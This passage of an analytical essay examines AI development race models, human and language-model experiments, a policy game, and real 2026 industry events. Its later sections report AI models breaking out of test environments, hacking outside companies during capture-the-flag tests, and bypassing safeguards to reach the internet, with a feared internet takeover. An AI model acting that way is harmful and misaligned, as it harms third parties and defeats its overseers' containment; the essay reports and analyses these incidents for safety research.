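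A company that recruits cautious people might therefore not race cautiously if its rivals don't. This is only weak evidence, because the players were individuals with a few pounds at stake, and the experiment didn't test whether groups with varied members decide differently.

Small developers in the simulations copy a successful Safe hub, but in the experiment the players who were behind sometimes became more reckless. If real developers react this way, a dominant company could push its rivals towards Unsafe just by being ahead. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because a hub in the simulations is rich from running many races at once, whereas a leader in the experiment is ahead in its only race.

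The strong response to a rival's last move suggests another way hubs might matter. A developer with 40 rivals takes part in 40 races, so its caution or recklessness could spread through those responses, even if its rivals ignore its income. But the players on the uneven network in 2012 also responded to one another's choices, and they cooperated no more than the players on the lattice.

Pham and colleagues report that winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Under the rules, Unsafe is the only way to gain ground, so an outright winner has always played it more than the loser. The difference therefore doesn't show whether leaders relax.

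A proper test of the diversity claim would have people play the race, with its prize and its risks, on both even and uneven networks, and would give some randomly chosen players a head start. Nobody in this literature has reported such an experiment.

### AI agents in the same race

Researchers may want to use AI agents instead of people in such experiments, because they can run thousands of races cheaply and give every player a different character. Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, usually against another copy of the same model. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

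An algorithm then grouped the players' sequences of moves and positions without using predefined strategies. It found eleven patterns among the 760 sequences and left 98 unassigned. All eleven patterns occurred among people. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them, and 95% of those from GPT-5-nano fell into three.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the models. The human sequences came from 340 different people, while each model produced 60 sequences. One person playing 60 races might look repetitive too. The sample also contained far more people than runs of any one model, so the algorithm was more likely to recognise patterns common among people. The result is still a useful warning to researchers who want to simulate an industry that many copies of one model are a poor substitute for many different developers.

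A model can play Unsafe about as often as people do and still behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of Unsafe play was almost the same as people's, but more than half its sequences matched none of the eleven patterns. When Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each group's next move, the rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost all the time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, whereas people's behaviour changed only slightly.

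In the test most relevant to diversity, Pham and colleagues told some agents that they represented executives with one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious attitude to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the measured attitude to risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (−0.015). Simulating a varied industry by giving each agent a different attitude would therefore probably overstate how much attitudes matter, because the agents follow the description much more closely than people follow their own inclinations.

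### Races of three to five agents

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five agents, using two of the models. Unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of agents.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

These results can't settle the earlier argument about whether more developers mean more danger, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, and adding players also changed the payoffs. Two Safe players each earn 1 a round, but five Safe players each lose 0.2, because they share the same market while each pays the full cost of precautions. Everyone does better if all are Safe once the maximum risk passes 13% with two players, or about 33% with five.

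The effect of position also varied. Without any instruction about character, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that trailing players take more risks. With the boldest characters, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal occurs mostly because agents already inclined to play Unsafe pull ahead. Position hardly mattered for GPT-5.4-nano.

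### Whether the agents understood the race

An agent can choose a legal move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with 685 answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always gave the right payoff for a single round. But it was right only 22% of the time when it had to work out how a move changed the state of the race, and 17% when it had to calculate an expected payoff.

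Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a small model and wasn't one of the seven in the main comparison. Those seven may well have understood the race better, but without running the same test on them, we can't tell whether a cautious model was weighing the risk or reacting to the word "Unsafe".

Wording affected Qwen's behaviour. The researchers replaced the names of the two actions with the letters P and Q, and presented the same race through several different stories. Six of the stories changed Qwen's behaviour compared with a plain description when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe, although the game was identical. Qwen also did badly on a comprehension test for these versions, so the differences can't be read as changes in strategy.

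Other work shows the same sensitivity in models asked to act for governments. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put language models in charge of simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes an arms race over autonomous weapons in which each state has an incentive to press ahead. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits. One scenario is little evidence of how either model behaves in general, but the outcome of a simulated summit could depend on which company's model represented each side.

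For now, a race between AI agents is mainly evidence about those agents. If a simulation of laboratories showed that diversity made the race safer, readers could reasonably ask whether the result held with another model and different names for the actions, and whether each agent could keep track of who was ahead. Agents are more useful for trying out an experiment before running it with people, when a confusing rule or a badly chosen payoff would be expensive to discover.

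### Policy games with several roles

Policy simulation games lack most of this control, but they let players do more of what real developers can do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played between 2020 and 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people, represent the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort and takes up to two policy actions, such as signing a treaty, recruiting a rival's staff or launching a cyberattack. Teams can keep their choices secret.

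Company teams spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety mattered, but often neglected it in their own research until the last moment. In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to release the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety reasons, and no team ever took it. Many of the players already knew about the dangers. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Knowing about the danger evidently wasn't enough to make these players wait, at least in a game.

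Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. Each then rolled dice to see whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, three released together would all be safe only 51% of the time. Most of the race models leave out this danger because they include only the winner's precautions.

The number of separate players also tended to shrink during a session. The Chinese government and the Chinese company usually planned their moves together, although nobody had told them to, and the American companies tended to side with their own government. A race among four participants could therefore become a contest between two blocs. Agreements didn't reliably stop the race. In the few sessions where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator privately asked each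 one whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated.

Early versions of the game also included teams that could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern it. These teams had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. This suggests that adding different kinds of participants to a race does little unless they have some power over the developers, although the game's designers decided how much power each team had.

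Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues acknowledge several limits of this evidence. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the results of the players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The game is partly meant to teach people about the dangers of a race, so it makes a race likely from the start. Players who release a dangerous system also don't have to face the consequences, and delaying in the last turn of the game may feel like an anticlimax.

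## Compare the models with actual AI companies

A simulated developer has four rivals on average, copies those that earn more, and is either Safe or Unsafe. Actual AI companies differ on all three points. Most of the differences weaken the case that unequal connections make a race safer, though a few strengthen it.

### A handful of developers in one race

The scale-free networks contain 1,000 developers. The number of real frontier companies depends on where one draws the line, but the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") mentions a lawsuit seeking to stop AI development that names only five: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

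If these five developers all compete with one another, each has four rivals, which is also the average in the simulated networks. But five developers can average four rivals only if everyone competes with everyone. No developer can then be a hub, so this is the baseline race, in which diversity of connections has no effect because every developer has the same number.

Adding Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and a few smaller firms might bring the number to ten. With ten developers and the same average, the largest possible hub has nine rivals. In the early example, a Safe hub with nine Safe rivals earns 459 per round, while an Unsafe neighbour with three rivals earns at most 227, so the neighbour would still copy the hub. The hub effect can therefore occur with ten developers instead of a thousand, but only if one has far more rivals than the rest, and the largest AI companies mostly have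 the same rivals.

A more serious mismatch is that simulated developers copy one another only between finished races. Each gets an average of one chance to copy per generation, and a run on a scale-free network lasts 10,000 generations. An AI company that reviewed its safety policy once a month would need more than 800 years to have as many chances. The simulated networks may settle much sooner, but even 20 generations would mean 20 finished races. If there is only one final prize, real developers have to choose their safety policies before anyone has won it.

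Until then, companies can compare only current income. In the model, income without the prize drives the late race, in which hubs tended towards Unsafe development unless someone committed them to safety. A company that copies today's highest earner might therefore behave as if the prize were distant when it is near.

Investors complicate this because they pay in advance for a share of the expected prize. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If developers watch one another's valuations more than their revenue, their comparisons already include the expected prize, and the early race may be a better description.

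### What companies copy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that recruits help spread safety practices between AI companies, as part of a process he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

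This resembles the copying rule in that a practice spreads because it brings success, but here the practice itself causes the success. In the simulations, neighbours copy a rich hub whether it is Safe or Unsafe. Among real companies, a recruit who explains why they chose a competitor tells the losing company exactly what it lacked. As long as talented people prefer careful employers, this copying would favour safety even if every developer had the same number of rivals. Amodei thinks the effect is stronger for the leading company, though it also works for companies that are behind.

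The evidence is thin. Amodei doesn't identify the practices or the companies that adopted them, and he runs the company whose strategy he is defending. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever it is proud of, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care.

Amodei acknowledges that the strategy also has an internal conflict, because being ahead gives a company more influence over others' safety practices but also accelerates the field. thezvi argues that Anthropic's example leads rivals to copy its pursuit of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) along with its precautions, and that this does more harm than good if the precautions are inadequate. The simulations hardly allow for a developer that is both careful and fast. They come closest in the test where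 Cimpeanu and colleagues sped up some committed safe hubs, which helped only slightly.

### Paying for safety once

In the simulations, a Safe hub pays for precautions separately for each rival. Some of Anthropic's spending in 2026 instead protects everything the company builds, however many competitors it has. UA.News reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, to make them harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. This difference favours the diversity result, because paying only once makes a large Safe developer much more competitive in a long race.

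The assumption that income adds up over connections is harder to defend, and most of the safety benefit depends on it. Connections don't always bring comparable wealth. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests how well AI models can hack, works with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that it raised $80 million in a 2025 funding round. That is about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its listing. Working with all the leading developers hasn't made Irregular nearly as rich as they are, but this doesn't refute the assumption, because Irregular isn't a competitor in the race.

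### The best-connected companies may be suppliers

Cimpeanu and colleagues believe that the network connecting real AI developers is very uneven, but they did not measure it and acknowledge that they can't be sure. They support the belief with research on collaboration between firms and on scientists who write papers together. However, the links in their simulations join rivals rather than partners, and a network of partners can be uneven when the network of rivals is not.

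A rough map of the industry needs several kinds of link.

| Kind of link | Example | Who has the most links |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all build general-purpose models | No developer stands out |
| Safety testing | Irregular tests models from all four | A supplier |
| Chips | Nvidia sells to most large developers | A supplier |
| Investment and computing | Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent it computing | Cloud companies, some of which also build models |
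| Staff | Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in 2026 | Needs data on job changes |

The table is a sketch drawn from well-known cases, and it doesn't weight the links as a proper map would. Even so, the companies with the most links in testing and chips don't compete to build the leading model. Google is harder to classify because it is Anthropic's investor, supplier and rival.

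If suppliers are the real hubs, their influence may not favour caution. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has urged AI companies to run as fast as they can and pause if they feel things are out of control. He disagrees with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who think the industry needs to slow down. The longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, notes his commercial interest, since fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia's chips.

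A regulator could still use suppliers to influence the race. In the simulations, a hub committed to safety works because other developers find it worth copying. Nvidia could instead refuse to sell chips to a company that skipped precautions, though its influence would depend on how easily developers could buy chips elsewhere.

The map also doesn't fit the assumption that companies imitate the same companies they compete with. A laboratory might learn a safety method from a shared evaluator or a new employee. Research on general cooperation games found that having players learn from different players than they interact with can help or hurt cooperation, so this mismatch doesn't clearly count for or against diversity.

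### Four developers with one evaluator

In 2026, models from all four of Irregular's large clients broke into real computer systems during its tests. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model tries to hack into a fictional target to find hidden information. Anthropic, one of the clients, had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the set-up meant they could reach the internet.

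Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations, mostly by simple means such as weak passwords, and treated what they found as part of the exercise. In OpenAI's case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, describes both, along with a Meta model's attack on an outside company's online service. Google's Gemini entered three companies in May, once by cracking a password and twice with login details it found in public, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. (OpenAI's better-known attack on the AI platform Hugging Face was a separate incident, in which models used a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated environment.)

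Anthropic disclosed its test incidents on July 30, OpenAI and Meta followed within a week, and Google confirmed its case in September. Irregular then said that all four were the same issue. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that a single badly configured test environment is mainly a problem with a supplier, and that the incidents would suggest something about the models if the four laboratories had lost control of them separately.

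The case also shows that different developers' precautions aren't necessarily independent. Suppose any evaluator has a 10% chance of making such an error. If four developers use separate evaluators whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer is affected is 34%, and the chance that all four are is one in 10,000. If they share an evaluator, both chances are 10%. Sharing therefore makes failures less frequent but affects more developers when one occurs, and the expected number of affected developers is 0.4 either way.

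Larger failures are worse if simultaneous attacks could overwhelm defenders, or if each developer relies on the others to notice that something is wrong. When break-ins do little damage, a shared failure may be easier to deal with, because one fix works for everyone.

Sharing an evaluator also helped spread the warning. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It began the review because of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Meta and Google learned of theirs when Irregular told them. With separate evaluators, Meta and Google would not have received that warning, though they might also have avoided the error.

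The developers' models did not all react to the error the same way. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the systems as real. TechRadar contrasts this with the incidents at other companies. If this is accurate, a difference between developers limited the damage after their shared precautions failed. But this is Google's own account, and Google originally decided that the incidents didn't warrant public disclosure because they caused no harm.

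The same trade-off will arise with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier developer have them and gives METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example. If every company chose METR, its staff could compare practices across the industry, but they would probably overlook the same problems at each company.

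### Companies that are partly safe

Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 was partly Safe and partly Unsafe. On November 30, it announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.) *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. But Anthropic had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month, and its smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

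The race model gives some sense of how large a step this was. Suppose a project would take 46 weeks without a six-week delay and 52 with it. The speed advantage from skipping the delay, s, is then 1.13, well below the 1.5 in the earlier examples. Yet a developer with an equally careful rival would still do better by skipping the delay unless the probability of disaster from doing so was above 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.56. Even for a one-day delay, the threshold would be about 0.5, because the developer would get the whole prize instead of half by finishing a day earlier.

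Anthropic's leaders probably didn't think that keeping to schedule carried a risk of that size. More likely, they don't believe that six weeks will decide who wins, or they care about harm that the model leaves out. The first explanation would mean that the race is less dangerous than the model implies, with or without hubs. A developer that loses little by taking small safety steps doesn't need a successful neighbour to show that safety is worthwhile.

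Cimpeanu and colleagues mention mixed strategies as a subject for later work. They expect mixed strategies to change little in the early race but more in the late one, at least where connections are equal.

Amodei's proposals for legislation suggest a limit to how cautious a company will be on its own. According to UA.News, he wants the law to impose an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of that. We would expect this difference in a social dilemma, where each company accepts more caution if its rivals must do the same. The difference doesn't prove that there is such a dilemma, because Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and may extend them.

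### When another company has the accident

In the simulations, a disaster takes away the gains of the developers that took the risk and harms nobody else. The incidents of 2026 instead harmed outside organisations, whose systems the models entered, while the developers that had built the models lost little apart from some trust.

As the section on identical developers explained, harm that falls on everyone equally can't discourage developers that only copy the highest earner. Real companies can respond to it in other ways. One of these, shock at a disaster, doesn't appear in the simulations because simulated developers compare average payoffs. Those averages include the risk of disaster as a steady discount, but no disaster ever happens at a particular moment.

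Anthropic responded this way when it reviewed its test runs after the Hugging Face attack. In his September essay, Amodei told every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. He feared that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Learning from a rival's accident makes the industry safer even without unequal connections, so it weakens the case that diversity is needed. But it gives some support to a different kind of diversity, in which developers take different risks. Each then has more kinds of accident to learn from, provided that the early ones are small and the companies disclose them. We can't take disclosure for granted, since Irregular told Google about the break-ins in July and Google stayed silent until September.

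### Did one company's restraint spread?

If prominent developers lead the rest, then when one of them takes a cautious step, other developers should take similar steps. Events in the autumn of 2026 look like a test of this.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Anthropic | Committed itself to embedded evaluators and called for slower progress | Faster AI progress and the Hugging Face attack |
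| September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of most of its most capable models | A model had bypassed safeguards to reach the internet |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Delayed pre-training and adopted the 14-day wait | To improve security and alignment, with no incident behind it |
| November 30 | OpenAI | Called for limits on superintelligence and common safety standards | To preserve human control |

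Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said almost immediately that he agreed with Amodei's September essay, and Elon Musk expressed support. In November, OpenAI published its essay within hours of Anthropic's. At first sight, Anthropic led and others followed.

The details fit imitation less well. OpenAI paused training more than two months before Anthropic announced its delay, so OpenAI went first on the step that required the most sacrifice. The pause also followed a breach of OpenAI's own safeguards, which gave it a separate reason to stop. And the two November essays came too close together for OpenAI to have seen whether Anthropic had benefited from its delay, which the copying rule requires.

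The slowdown may have begun before Amodei's first essay. On August 19, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that companies at the frontier seemed to have "sort of paused". He compared the situation to a motor race in which all the drivers slow down behind a safety car, but said there was no formal agreement. He also discussed "pacing the frontier", which is the title of a letter from AI company employees, before Amodei gave the idea more prominence.

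Several things besides imitation could have made developers more cautious at about the same time:

- They all knew about the Hugging Face attack, and four of them had had incidents with Irregular.
- The White House was planning to vet frontier models before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry body to test them.
- Employees and former employees were warning about the dangers in public. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.
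- The Democrats, some of whom wanted new restrictions on AI, were due to take control of Congress in January 2027.

Any of these could have affected several companies at once, and none depends on one company copying another.

Other explanations are less flattering. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, and AI regulation has become a very public issue. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, thinks a slowdown would simply save the laboratories money, because each new model costs far more than the last. UA.News reports all three views.

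Albergotti's point matters for the race models, which assume that slowing down puts a company at a disadvantage. Both companies say that it does. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones. But a company that wants rules to bind its rivals has a reason to emphasize the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

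Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay, by 5% in one account and 16% in another. A broker also recommended the shares that day, and they joined a major index, so the delay may have had nothing to do with the rise. But other developers may still copy Anthropic's caution if they conclude that the market rewarded it.

Both companies also kept releasing frontier models during these months, saying that they meant to moderate the pace without stopping. The September statements from Altman and Musk are weak evidence that anyone's behaviour changed, because it is easy to agree in words. OpenAI's pause is better evidence of restraint, but poor evidence that restraint spread. These events therefore barely test either the economic models of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which one firm's convincing commitment slows its rivals, or Gan's warning that rivals may speed up instead.

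Competition law could make real companies behave more like simulated ones, because companies that can't negotiate without legal risk can still watch and imitate one another. A joint promise by competitors to slow down might count as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. Amodei acknowledged the problem in September and said that some forms of coordination would need government support.

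His legislative proposals somewhat resemble the idea of committing the hubs. He wants the new rules to apply only to companies whose models are the most capable or close to it, with regulators setting the cut-off. This would select a small minority of developers, but by capability rather than by number of rivals. The rules would legally bind these companies, so they wouldn't rely on other developers following the companies' example.

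### Who works for the developers

The evidence on diverse teams raised the question of whether a varied staff makes an AI developer more careful, which only data from the companies could answer. Anthropic said with its November announcement that dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. UA.News doesn't compare these numbers with the company's total headcount, so they don't show what share of its effort goes into safety. The figures also don't cover the employees' backgrounds, expertise or attitudes to risk.

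Axios reported in November that some Anthropic employees had come to expect that humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, which hints at differences of opinion within the company. Amodei rejected the idea and disputed the reporting. One such report isn't enough to establish how many employees hold a view, and resignations can change the balance of opinion. When someone like Coxon leaves because the company seems reckless, public debate gains a critic, but opinion within the company becomes slightly more uniform.

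Figures on the sex or ethnicity of all employees would be of limited use, even if every developer published them, because most staff at a large technology company have no say in whether to release a frontier model. Useful data would describe the people on the release committee, the safety teams and the board, including their expertise and their power to delay a launch.

OpenAI's history shows why a board's formal power isn't enough. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most employees threatened to leave, he returned within days, and most of the directors then left. The board had not given safety as its reason, but any board that wants to stop a launch may face the same pressure from staff and investors. A list of directors and their backgrounds would not show how much pressure they could withstand.

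### What to measure

To fit a race model to real companies, researchers would need an observable measure for each quantity in the model. The table lists some possible measures and the main obstacle to each.

| In the model | What to measure | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Links between rivals | How often two companies compete for the same customer | Contracts and bids are often confidential |
| Links for imitation | The order in which companies adopt the same safety practice | A shared shock can produce the same order |
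| Speed advantage, s | Planned and actual training dates, with and without precautions | Companies may not reveal their original plans |
| Cost of precautions, c | Staff and computing devoted to safety | The same work may also improve the product |
| Chance of discovery, p_fo | Time between a lapse and its disclosure, and the sales lost afterwards | Undiscovered lapses are missing |
| Disaster probability, p_r | Serious near misses, counting a shared cause once | Tests may not resemble real use |

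The Irregular incidents show how easily one could get some of these numbers wrong. Google's break-ins took place in May and became public about four months later, in September. The monthly chance of discovery is probably lower than the roughly one in four this delay alone would suggest, because a sample of lapses that have come to light leaves out any that stayed secret. p_fo also assumes that customers reject the product once they know, which would have to show up in sales.

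Near misses also need careful interpretation. Anthropic's models entered three organisations in 141,006 reviewed runs, or about one for every 47,000 runs. If only a small fraction of those runs had a way to reach the internet, this figure greatly understates how often models entered an organisation when they had the opportunity. Counting the incidents at all four developers as independent would instead overstate how often evaluators make the errors behind them.

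Researchers would also have to measure how far ahead each developer is. OpenAI has proposed publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so the figures would be hard to compare. An outside evaluator could run the same test on every model, but it would then hold the information about rivals' capability that can make a close race more dangerous.

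Researchers could use Anthropic's 14-day wait to test whether developers imitate each other. Before the outcome is known, they could record which developers compete most directly with Anthropic for customers and staff, then track who adopts a similar wait and when. If its closest rivals move first, and only after the wait has visibly helped Anthropic or at least not hurt it, that would support the copying rule. If several developers adopt a wait in the same week, after a new law or another accident, something other than copying probably explains it.
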